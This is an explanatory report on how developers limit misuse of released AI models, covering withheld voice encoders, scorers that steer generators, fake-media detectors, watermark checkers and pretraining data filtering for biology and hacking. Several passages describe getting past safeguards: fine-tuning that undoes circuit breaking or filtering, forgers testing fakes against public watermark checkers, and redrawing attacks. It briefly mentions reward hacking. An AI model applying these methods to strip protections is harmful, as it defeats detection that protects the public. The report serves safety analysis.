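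ZONOS2 followed in 2026, also with a licence that allows commercial use. It has 8 billion weights but uses 900 million at a time, so it can reply quickly enough for conversation. Zyphra's *ZONOS2* demonstrates the model with the voices of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and David Attenborough, among others.

Once Qwen3-TTS was public, withholding Voxtral's encoder could prevent only the harm that Voxtral would have added, which was probably small. A fraudster who wanted to copy an English or Spanish voice could download Qwen3-TTS and did not need Voxtral's encoder. Kyutai's decision was somewhat easier to justify because Kyutai made it half a year before Qwen3-TTS was released, although open models that could copy voices less convincingly already existed then.

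Quality is one of two things that could have made Voxtral's contribution larger than that. In Mistral's own test, listeners comparing copied voices preferred Voxtral TTS to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a hosted commercial model, in 68.4% of cases, against 58.3% when both systems used preset voices. Voxtral's lead over that rival was therefore larger in voice copying, the feature Mistral left out of the public files. But the test doesn't show how much better Voxtral is than Qwen3-TTS, the comparison that matters here, and a scam call over a poor phone line may not need the best copy available.

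The other is language, since Voxtral TTS covers Arabic, Hindi and Dutch, none of which is among the ten languages of Qwen3-TTS. Listeners preferred Voxtral's copied voices to those of ElevenLabs in 79.8% of cases in Hindi and 72.9% in Arabic, while in Dutch the two were level. Speakers of Hindi and Arabic may therefore have gained some protection from Mistral's decision, at least until outsiders restored the function or another open model covered their languages. An estimate of added risk based on English alone would miss this protection.

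The restriction mostly affected honest users. Slator reports that developers on forums such as Reddit complained chiefly about the missing voice customisation and the licence. Mistral had promoted the model to businesses as one they could run on their own servers without sending audio to anyone, but a company that wants its own announcer's voice has to upload a recording unless it can negotiate a private arrangement. Users of the public files also have less control over mood, because they can't add a sample of a preset speaker sounding angry or sad.

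MegaTTS 3 drew a similar complaint. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, twpc, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argued that publishing the encoder would let the community find and fix vulnerabilities, and that withholding it limited what people could study. Withholding it does limit study, but the danger comes from the encoder's intended use, copying a voice from a recording, and outside inspection would not fix that.

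A developer in Mistral's position can still reasonably decide not to let its own product be used for impersonation, even if a fraudster will use another. The decision inconveniences few users when most are happy with a preset voice. It also puts a small obstacle in the way of people who would try copying a colleague's voice if the feature were there, but would not look for another model or a rebuilt encoder. The number of such people is unknown, since neither Mistral nor Kyutai can see what users do with the files they download.

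## Is a detector or scorer safe to publish without the generator?

Mistral published its speech generator but withheld a small part that feeds it. A developer can instead keep the generator private and publish a scorer, such as a detector of fake images or a model that rates how well a picture fits a caption. A scorer can't produce text, images or speech by itself, but someone who already has an ordinary generator can use the scorer to choose or steer that generator's outputs. Together, the two can do part of what the withheld generator would have done.

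### How a scorer steers a generator

Suppose a generator draws random pictures of every kind and takes no instructions, while a scorer rates how well a picture matches the words "a red bicycle in the snow". The simplest way to get that picture is to draw a large number and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number drawn. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, treat this and several more elaborate methods as ways of approximating one formula:

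p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(λ × s(x))

Here x is one possible output, such as a picture, and p₀(x) is the probability that the ordinary generator produces it. The score is s(x), and λ sets how strongly the score counts. The probability that the combined system produces x is p(x). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side has to be divided by its total over all possible outputs to make the probabilities add up to 1.

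If λ is 0, the system behaves like the ordinary generator. If λ is 1, each extra point of score makes a picture about 2.7 times as likely. As λ grows, only the highest-scoring pictures remain. Uehara and colleagues show that this formula gives the best balance between a high average score and staying close to what the generator would normally produce.

The formula also shows why a scorer can replace part of a generator. Suppose s(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a picture fits the caption, and λ is 1. Then exp(s(x)) is that probability, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule: the probability of a picture given the caption is proportional to the probability of the picture multiplied by the probability that the caption fits it. A text-to-image generator must model both what pictures look like and which pictures fit which captions, so an ordinary generator can supply the first part and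 a scorer the second.

### A search through 100,000 pictures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 of the generator's pictures shows the wanted scene. The scorer passes 99% of these and wrongly passes 0.1% of the others. Out of 100,000 pictures, it passes nearly all of the 10 or so that show the scene, along with about 100 that don't.

The scorer has cut the pile from 100,000 pictures to about 110 and raised the share that show the scene from 0.01% to 9%. A person can look through 110 pictures in a few minutes and pick out the right ones, which would be impractical with the original 100,000. In practice, the generator and scorer together can now produce a scene on request, although nobody trained the generator to take requests.

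The scorer's mistakes limit how much of the output can show the scene. If every picture that passes scores 1 and every other picture scores 0, setting λ to 7 raises the ratio of passing to failing pictures about 1,100-fold, and about 5% of the output shows the scene. A larger λ brings that share closer to 9% but never above it, because pictures that passed wrongly have the same score as those that passed correctly. Only a better scorer or a person can tell them apart. If the scorer wrongly passed 0.05% of pictures instead of 0.1%, the limit would be about 17%.

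The generator also limits the search. If it produced the scene only once in ten million pictures, a batch of 100,000 would probably not contain it, and the about 100 pictures the scorer passed would all be wrong.

Drawing thousands of pictures to keep a few is wasteful. Someone who has the scorer's weights can instead calculate which small change to an unfinished picture would raise its score, make the change and repeat. If the developer hosts the scorer, users can't do this because they see only the score. But they can still select among finished pictures, and many of the steering methods in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) need only the scores. Hosting therefore slows steering and lets the developer limit requests, but it doesn't make steering impossible.

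Steering has also become faster. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) used scorers of human preference to steer FLUX.2-klein, a recent image generator. The method reached the highest scores in every setting tested and took 30–65% less time than the alternatives. However, a high score isn't always a good result, because strong steering can push a generator towards outputs that exploit flaws in the scorer, a problem called reward hacking.

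### CLIP and DALL-E

On 5 January 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP and DALL-E. CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, scored how well captions fit an image. DALL-E generated pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI published CLIP's weights but never published the part of DALL-E that generated the pictures.

*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) explains how DALL-E worked. An encoder turned a picture into 1,024 tokens, and a decoder turned tokens back into a picture. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, read a caption and predicted the picture tokens that should follow. It had 12 billion weights and learnt from 250 million pictures with text. OpenAI published the encoder and decoder, and said in the notes to its *DALL-E* code that the transformer was not included.

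OpenAI used CLIP, a scorer it had released, to improve DALL-E's output. For each caption, DALL-E's transformer produced 512 pictures and CLIP ranked them by how well they matched. People who compared the top-ranked pictures with those of an earlier system judged DALL-E's more realistic 90% of the time, and some of that quality came from CLIP's ranking. *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (2023) applies the same idea to speech and explains that the method needs a scorer strong enough to tell good matches from bad.

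Some outsiders trained smaller imitations of the missing transformer, but others quickly found a way to do without it. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a history of the period, programmers and artists worked out how to steer existing image generators with CLIP within a day of its release. Within a couple of weeks, Ryan Murdock, an artist and machine learning researcher, had published The Big Sleep, a program that combined CLIP with an older generator. Less than eight hours after OpenAI released DALL-E's encoder and decoder, Murdock was showing pictures made with CLIP and the decoder.

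The best-known combination came in April, when Murdock and others paired CLIP with VQGAN, an image generator from Heidelberg University. Stochastic Labs' *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)* credits Murdock with the idea. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the method:

1. Start with a random code, which VQGAN's decoder turns into a picture.
2. Use CLIP to turn the picture and the caption into two lists of numbers, and measure how far apart they are.
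3. Calculate which change to the code would bring the lists closer together, and make it.
4. Repeat 400 times.

Neither network needed further training. But when CLIP's scores alone guided the generator, the pictures tended to lack structure or contain patches of unwanted texture. Crowson and colleagues improved the pictures by averaging the score over many cropped and altered copies of each one, and by adding a penalty that kept the code small. The penalty acts roughly like p₀ in the formula, since it discourages codes far from those the generator normally uses.

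Crowson and colleagues then asked people to rate how well pictures matched their captions, on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. An independent imitation of DALL-E averaged 2.7, and two versions of GLIDE, a later OpenAI generator, averaged 2.3 and 3.3. The other models' pictures were the best of five attempts, while VQGAN-CLIP's were first attempts. VQGAN and CLIP together had 227 million weights, less than 2% as many as DALL-E's transformer.

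These ratings don't show that outsiders had matched DALL-E. OpenAI refused Crowson and colleagues access to it, so they could test only the imitation. They used just 12 captions of their own choosing and told raters to put the match with the caption above the quality of the picture. *Alien Dreams* praises the results but calls them weird, trippy and abstract, and less precise than DALL-E's. Withholding the transformer did not stop people from making pictures from text, but for a time it kept them from making the convincing ones a forger needs.

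OpenAI could hardly have foreseen this from CLIP alone, since CLIP was valuable for sorting and searching images and little about it suggested that people would draw with it. It also became more useful for drawing after its release, because people could usually plug each new public generator into it. A developer who publishes a scorer therefore has to consider the generators that other people will publish later, and cannot recall the scorer when a much better generator appears.

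### A toxicity predictor in reverse

Drug designers often pair a generator that proposes molecules with a scorer that predicts whether they are toxic. They give the toxicity score a negative weight, so a high score makes a molecule less likely to be generated. Changing the sign of that weight makes the same pair search for toxic molecules, without any new training.

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment that researchers at a small American drug-discovery company ran while preparing for a conference on the security risks of new science. Their software normally steered away from toxic molecules. When they reversed that preference, it quickly proposed many molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them. The experiment shows how easily someone can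 reverse a safety tool, but not whether the unfamiliar molecules would be as toxic as predicted or whether anybody could produce them.

An unreliable toxicity predictor is less useful to a would-be poisoner than an unreliable picture scorer is to an artist, because the artist can reject 100 bad pictures at a glance, whereas checking a single molecule takes a laboratory and specialist skill. This protection weakens as predictors become more accurate, and drug designers also want accurate predictors.

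Urbina and colleagues published their account as a warning and left out the molecules. They recommended that developers offer such models through a hosted service and share the code and data only on request. Their company would restrict access, or use a hosted service, for any models it opened to outsiders in future. A hosted service suits legitimate use fairly well, because a chemist can send a few dozen candidates to the server to be checked, and the host can notice someone screening huge numbers to find toxic ones. But much of the data behind toxicity predictors is public, so withholding one predictor delays people who can't train another but does little to stop a competent chemist who can.

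### When the generator is the best detector

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) argued that keeping a generator private could leave people less safe. Its researchers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had built Grover, a language model that wrote news articles from details such as a headline and a date. Raters found human-written propaganda more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it, scoring it 2.42 out of 3, up from 2.19.

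"Defending Against Neural Fake News" reports a test of detectors trained on 5,000 articles by the language model Grover and 5,000 by people. On other articles, where guessing would be right half the time, the best existing detectors reached 73% accuracy and a detector made from Grover itself reached 92%.

Size accounts for part of that gap. The winning detector had 1.5 billion weights, while the others in the comparison had at most about 355 million. Against the largest generator, a Grover detector with 355 million weights reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for a GPT-2 detector of the same size. Grover's own advantage was therefore closer to 10 points than to 20. The table shows the accuracy of Grover detectors and why size matters.

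| Detector's weights | Generator with 1.5 billion weights | Generator with 355 million | Generator with 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

Detectors did well when they were at least as large as the generator and much worse when they were smaller. If only the attacker has a large model, the defender has to use a detector smaller than the generator, the case shown in the lower left of the table.

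Zellers and colleagues suggest that a generator can detect its own text because it can identify the words it would have avoided. To keep its writing coherent, Grover chose each word only from the most probable ones, such as those that together had a 96% chance of coming next. People sometimes choose from the remaining 4%. If human writing followed the model's probabilities, the chance that 100 words in a row came from the top 96% would be 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. For 500 words, it would be about one in 700 million. A long article with no words from the remaining 4% is therefore suspicious, but a detector can recognize one only if it ranks words in much the same way as the generator.

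Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing generators was critical to defence. They published the code and the smaller models, and gave the weights of the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. Zellers explained in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient, that current models were not good enough to do much damage and that a serious adversary could train one like the largest Grover for about $35,000. Zellers also thought the process of vetting applicants was far from ideal, because it took a lot of time and the team had made up the rules itself.

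OpenAI soon found evidence against part of this argument. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that a detector based on RoBERTa, a language model that isn't built for generating text, recognised the output of the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. It also did better than a detector of equal capacity based on GPT-2. A good detector therefore needs many examples of the generator's output, but it can be based on a different model.

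A developer can help others build detectors by publishing examples of a model's output without the model itself, as OpenAI did in May 2019 while still holding back the largest GPT-2. Examples from a smaller public model help too. When Zellers and colleagues trained a detector with only 16 to 256 articles by the largest Grover, it did no better than guessing, but adding articles by a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%. Neither method covers everything an attacker might do, such as fine-tuning the model. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's simpler detectors fell to 76% when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, and defenders cannot collect examples from a fine-tuned model that they don't know exists.

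### Detection since Grover

A detector that is 92% or 95% accurate is less useful than it sounds. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a detector in everyday use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for audio. If a platform handles a billion clips a day and its detector wrongly flags one genuine clip in a thousand, staff have a million false alarms to review daily.

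The same arithmetic applies to the search through 100,000 pictures, but errors are a much smaller problem for the searcher than for a school. Someone looking for a particular picture can discard 100 wrong ones, while a school cannot use a detector that wrongly accuses 100 pupils for every ten it catches. A published scorer can therefore be good enough for misuse but too unreliable for defence.

Detectors of written text have had mixed results since then. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans et al., 2024) describes a detector that compares the predictions of two related public language models. In tests, it caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's text and wrongly flagged about one human text in 10,000, without training on any of ChatGPT's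 output. That result gives some support to Zellers and colleagues, since the method depends on public generators. But ChatGPT was not one of those generators, so keeping its weights private did not prevent the defence. The detector may also be less accurate on text that someone has rewritten to avoid detection.

Detectors of synthetic speech and images can fail in less obvious ways. San Roman and colleagues tested a classifier for speech from Voicebox, a generator built by Meta. It separated Voicebox's output perfectly from ordinary recordings, but when they passed the genuine recordings through the kind of software that produces a generator's final sound, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, depending on how much of each clip was synthetic. The classifier had apparently learnt to recognise traces of that software. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic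 Media Detection* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an image detector, which almost never raised a false alarm but missed more fakes than any other because its settings did not suit the new collection of pictures.

### Who may check for a watermark

Watermarking makes detection easier because the generator's developer cooperates. Software adds a hidden signal to every output, and a checker looks for that signal instead of relying on clues in the style. Meta's AudioSeal, built by San Roman and colleagues, adds a faint sound that people don't notice. Its checker can locate the watermarked parts of a recording to within a fraction of a second.

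Forgers can also use a public checker to test a fake, altering it until it passes. This is steering again, with a score that is high when the checker detects no watermark. OpenAI acknowledged the problem when it published its RoBERTa detector, which it called dual-use because the people it was meant to catch could study it too.

San Roman and colleagues measured how much the detector's secrecy matters for AudioSeal, an audio watermarking system, using attackers with three levels of knowledge. Attackers who had the detector's weights raised its error rate by about 80% while the sound stayed good. Those who could only train a copy with the same method and data, or who had only examples of watermarked audio, had to damage the sound noticeably to raise the error rate by 50%. The researchers concluded that developers can publish the training code but should keep the detector's weights private.

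Meta's public AudioSeal package includes a trained detector. Publishing it is reasonable if people treat the published version as a research tool, and any company that relies on the method trains its own generator and detector and keeps the detector private. A company that just installs the public package gets a watermark that a skilled attacker can remove.

Google has been more restrictive with SynthID, its watermark for images, video and other media. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and that only trusted testers could use the checking service. The paper treats releasing the component that adds the watermark and releasing the one that finds it as separate decisions. It compares keeping both internal, offering them as a service to other companies, and publishing one or both. Internal use gives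 attackers the least to work with. Publishing either component makes the watermark easier to remove, and publishing one model from a family can also help attackers target related models that Google keeps private.

Besides removing a watermark, an attacker can add one to a genuine photograph so that people dismiss the photograph as fake. Gowal and colleagues expect this forgery to matter more in the open setting, where removal is easy anyway. Their defences include a hidden message that depends on a secret key, and a database of images the generator has produced. A watermark would not count unless the image carrying it matched one in the database.

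Hosting the checker also lets Google limit how many questions each user asks, which slows down anyone testing small changes one at a time. The service can decline to answer in doubtful cases. Google can also update the checker when a new attack appears, though it must still recognise old watermarks for as long as the marked images circulate.

If only a company and its partners can read a watermark, a voter or local newspaper that receives a suspicious picture has no way to check it. In November 2025, Google let users of its Gemini app upload an image and ask whether it carried the company's watermark. That seems better than either publishing the detector or restricting it to partners, because the public can get an answer without getting the detector itself. Forgers can use the app too, so the protection depends on how strictly Google limits repeated queries.

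Evidence on how well SynthID survives tampering is mixed. Gowal and colleagues tested a version for outside partners on images altered in 30 common ways, such as cropping, compression and filters. With 0.1% of unmarked images wrongly flagged, the detector found 99.98% of the marks, compared with 90.6% for the next best system. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites later work in which basic alterations weakened SynthID's signal, and an attack that removed similar hidden marks by having another model redraw the picture. The weakened signal may still be detectable, so that result doesn't necessarily contradict Gowal and colleagues' findings. Redrawing is more serious because it doesn't require the detector, so keeping the detector private can't prevent it.

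Many fakes carry no watermark. *Abductive Corroboration* includes a test of 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X. OpenAI was introducing SynthID watermarks at the time, and they appeared in 36 of the pictures, the earliest posted on 25 April 2026. None of the pictures from other sources triggered the checker. A positive result was therefore good evidence that a picture was synthetic, but a negative result meant little. Software adds SynthID after the picture is finished, so people who run a downloaded generator on their own machines can skip that step.

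## Can dangerous skills be kept out by filtering the training data?

Mistral could hold back its speech encoder because the encoder is a separate network. A language model's knowledge of dangerous biology isn't stored in a separate file, so a developer who wants to publish the weights without that knowledge may filter the training data instead. A filtered model should have little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover by fine-tuning, unlike a model that has only learnt to refuse.

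Filtering has so far worked well for factual knowledge about biology but much less well for hacking, probably because a model can learn most of what a hacker needs from ordinary programming.

### How a filter works

People first have to decide what counts as dangerous and collect labelled examples, including harmless texts on similar subjects. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues assembled 198,184 labelled documents. Experts had labelled those on ordinary biology and on subjects close to biological weapons, and a language model labelled the general ones.

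A filter must check hundreds of millions of documents, so O'Brien and colleagues began with a simple keyword search. They used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the dangerous subjects, then searched every candidate training document for those terms. About 92% contained fewer than two of the terms and went into the training data without further checks.

The developer can delete all the rest or pass them to a classifier and remove only the documents that score above a chosen threshold.

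Finally, the developer trains the model from scratch on what is left, which takes far more computing than the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter in about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training needed. But Casper and colleagues warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a mistake in the filter may show up only when training ends, and the developer may then have to start again.

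### What the errors cost

Suppose a newsletter for poultry keepers contains this passage: "We lost forty hens in last spring's outbreak. Bird flu is a nasty pathogen, so keep new birds apart for a month." A filter that uses only keywords would delete the whole newsletter, including the advice on feed and fencing, if "outbreak" and "pathogen" were both on its list. A classifier would probably label the newsletter harmless and keep it.

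The classifier also makes mistakes. In another invented example, 1,000 out of a million documents are dangerous, and the keyword search flags 990 of them along with 83,000 harmless ones. If the developer deletes everything flagged, the model loses 8.4% of its training data, and the developer deletes about 84 harmless documents for every dangerous one. If a classifier then checks the flagged documents, recognising 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly rejecting 3% of the harmless ones, the harmless losses fall to about 2,500, but about 60 dangerous documents stay in the training data, up from 10.

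Those 60 can matter a lot, because a model picks up a filtered subject quickly when even a few documents get through. In *DETER* (2026), which uses medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in the training data at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. A developer who wants the filter to work therefore has to delete a good deal of harmless text. *DETER* also tests a finer method that hides individual words or phrases from the model instead of whole documents, so the newsletter could lose a sentence and keep the rest.

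Web text is in hundreds of languages, and a list of English terms will miss dangerous text in most of them. How dangerous a passage is also depends on its context, which a keyword search doesn't take into account. Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows yet whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, need more thorough filtering than small ones.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data for comparison. Each model processed 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter used the keyword search alone and removed about one document in twelve. A weaker filter added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which included more scientific and instructional text.

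O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learnt with multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Such tests can overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest of the four answers got 46% right, when guessing would get 25%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

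The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. They matched the unfiltered model on questions from 53 school and university subjects, on common-sense reasoning and on reading comprehension. But those 53 subjects excluded virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the material the filter was meant to remove. Ignorance of viruses was the intended result, but it would be a serious loss to a vaccine researcher. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size, so the test can't show whether a filter would hold back a much stronger one.

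The most important result is that the filtered models resisted learning the missing subjects even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on texts about those subjects for up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, typically failed within a few hundred steps of such tampering. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text. A company can therefore remove some safeguards by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents.

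The attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, roughly one part in 1,800 of what the model had already processed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. They think good data would be the bigger obstacle, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute, but less so if the facts are already available in an organised form.

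They also tried teaching models false information about the missing subjects, hoping this would be harder to correct than ignorance. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the invented texts taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

#### The open-book weakness

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one without the summary and then with it. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking helped because it interferes with how the model handles such text, whatever its source. A model with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

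This problem matters less for simple questions because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the right text for the model can also read it. It matters more for an agent that can search for dozens of papers, work out which ones are relevant and explain them to somebody who could not have understood them unaided.

A filtered model can still use the removed material if it is given access to it, which can be useful when the model is hosted. The developer could keep that material in a separate database and let only approved scientists' requests draw on it. An approved virologist would get full answers, while an anonymous user would get answers from a model that knows little about the subject. This doesn't work for published weights, since anyone running the model can connect it to any database.

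### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried filtering training data for hacking instead of biology, on a model about 400 times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. It announced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October 2026 and published the weights on 5 November, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which also has 2.8 trillion weights.

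Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily during training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security exercises that had got into the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. Moonshot removed the security material and exercises but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

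It then tested versions trained with and without the removal on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. The model passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | Equivalent number of tasks out of 21 |
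|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference from the scores. All five match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks without the security data, a gap that could easily be luck. The rise from 7 tasks for Kimi K3 to 17 for the released model is far too large to be luck. The test is therefore good evidence that the filtered model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, but only weak evidence that filtering held it back.

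Even if we take the scores at face value, the model still made most of the gain with filtering, improving on K3 by 47.7 points instead of 57.2, or 83% as much. The filter looks more effective when measured by the share of tasks the model failed, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can make more than three attempts.

#### Outside tests and the cost in coding

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity benchmarks and refused no questions on safety grounds, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models. Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it as long as general coding ability keeps improving.

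The new model scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, a test that NIST, the US standards agency, had also run on Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, and three leading closed models scored between 83% and 100%. Those results fit Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. But a criminal may prefer a slightly weaker model that runs without monitoring.

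The released model still does well on some tests of ordinary coding. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. It did much worse on Program Bench, another coding test, scoring 31.5% against 65.0% for Opus. Comparisons with rivals can't show whether the removal contributed to that low score. Answering that question would require the same tests on Moonshot's other version, which was trained without the removal, but the score table that IT之家 reproduces doesn't include it.

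Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The argument is reasonable, but it conflicts with the filtering, because proving that a flaw is real requires the ability Moonshot tried to reduce.

### What the 81% means

The simplest explanation for the score is that writing exploits is mostly programming. To exploit a flaw, a person has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unexpected input, run an attempt, study the error and try again. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs. Security texts add names for the kinds of flaw and a set of standard tricks. A model that programs well can find many of these by trial and error, or look them up.

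GLM-5.3, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, followed the same pattern. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai improved the model's coding and agent work solely by training its predecessor further, and that its skill at exploiting software rose as well. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights while it tested the risk. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, few of the model's failures at hacking came from gaps in its security knowledge, which also suggests that hacking skill depends largely on general ability. Filtering can't do much about general ability, which every developer is trying hard to increase.

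But Moonshot's experiment tested partial filtering. It removed security material only from the later stages of training, and K3.1 Pro started from the finished K3, which already solved a third of the tasks. K3.1 Pro therefore began with whatever K3 had learnt about hacking in its first and longest stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training and argue that this is why their models resisted tampering so well. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without security material at any stage might have scored well below 81%.

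The test was also close to an open-book exam, because Moonshot gave the model the source code and a hint. Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well whenever they were given the key information. A test that made the model find the flaw unaided would depend more on what it had learnt, and might show a bigger effect from the filter. But much of the world's software is open source, so real attackers often have the source code too, and the open-book test still represents some attacks fairly.

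### Hy4

Tencent, the company behind the Chinese messaging app WeChat, filtered out training material on cyberattack but kept material on defence. Its Hy4 model, released on 4 November 2026, was trained without material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The remaining security training covered finding software flaws and helping to fix them, Sunil and Baptista add in a fuller version of the story. An August preview of the model had 770 billion weights, TechNode reported.

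In theory, drawing the line at exploits is sensible because they mostly help attackers. Some defenders still lose out, including penetration testers and analysts who reverse engineer malicious software, working out what a finished program does without its source code.

Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software. They also judged it unable to make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. The filter may have worked, or Hy4 may have been too weak at programming to be dangerous anyway. Testing an otherwise identical model trained without the filter, like the one Moonshot tested, would show which explanation is right and how much the filter reduced Hy4's ordinary coding ability. Tencent said it would publish the weights later, with a report on its safety testing.

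Besides safety, these companies faced pressure from a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical systems. The journalists Ding and Anderson connect the proposal to the reduced hacking abilities of recent Chinese models. They also quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, who calls removing the material a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though "not perfect".

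### Viruses left out of biology models

Some biology models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so developers can filter these models' training data more precisely than if they had to guess from wording.

EvolutionaryScale built ESM3, which designs proteins, and published only the smallest version, with 1.4 billion weights. It left viral proteins and those of certain dangerous organisms out of that version's training data. In 2025 the Arc Institute published Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion weights, trained on sequences from every major branch of life. The institute included viruses that infect bacteria but left out those that infect animals, plants or fungi.

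In both cases, leaving out the data weakened the models where intended. Evo 2 could barely predict which mutations matter in the proteins of human viruses, although it did this well for human genes. The people who lost most were researchers with good reasons to study the excluded viruses, such as vaccine designers who want to know how a virus is likely to change and plant scientists who want to protect crops from disease. Gene therapists also lost out, because the modified, harmless viruses they use to carry working genes into patients' cells infect humans and are therefore excluded too. These researchers have to use an older or more specialised model.

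The protection from filtering may not last. A 2025 study of Evo 2 found that further training could restore part of the missing ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) ran a broader test, measuring how well protein models of several sizes predicted the effects of mutations and the contacts between parts of a protein. It concluded that filtering could be reversed at relatively low cost. The researchers withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code, and recommended adding controls on who can get models and data.

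This result is much less encouraging than that of O'Brien and colleagues, although both concern biology. One likely reason is the supply of data. In *Deep Ignorance*, the hard part of an attack was getting a well-organised collection of texts, whereas public databases already hold large numbers of sequences in an orderly form. Another is that a protein model learns how proteins in general fold and change, so it may need only a little more training to apply this to a new family, much as a good programmer needs little extra training to write an exploit.

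### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

A precise fact, such as the result of one laboratory experiment, appears in few documents, and if the filter removes them all, a model cannot work it out from the rest of the training data. A skill is spread over far more material, most of it harmless, so the model still learns the skill when the filter removes the few documents that describe its dangerous use.

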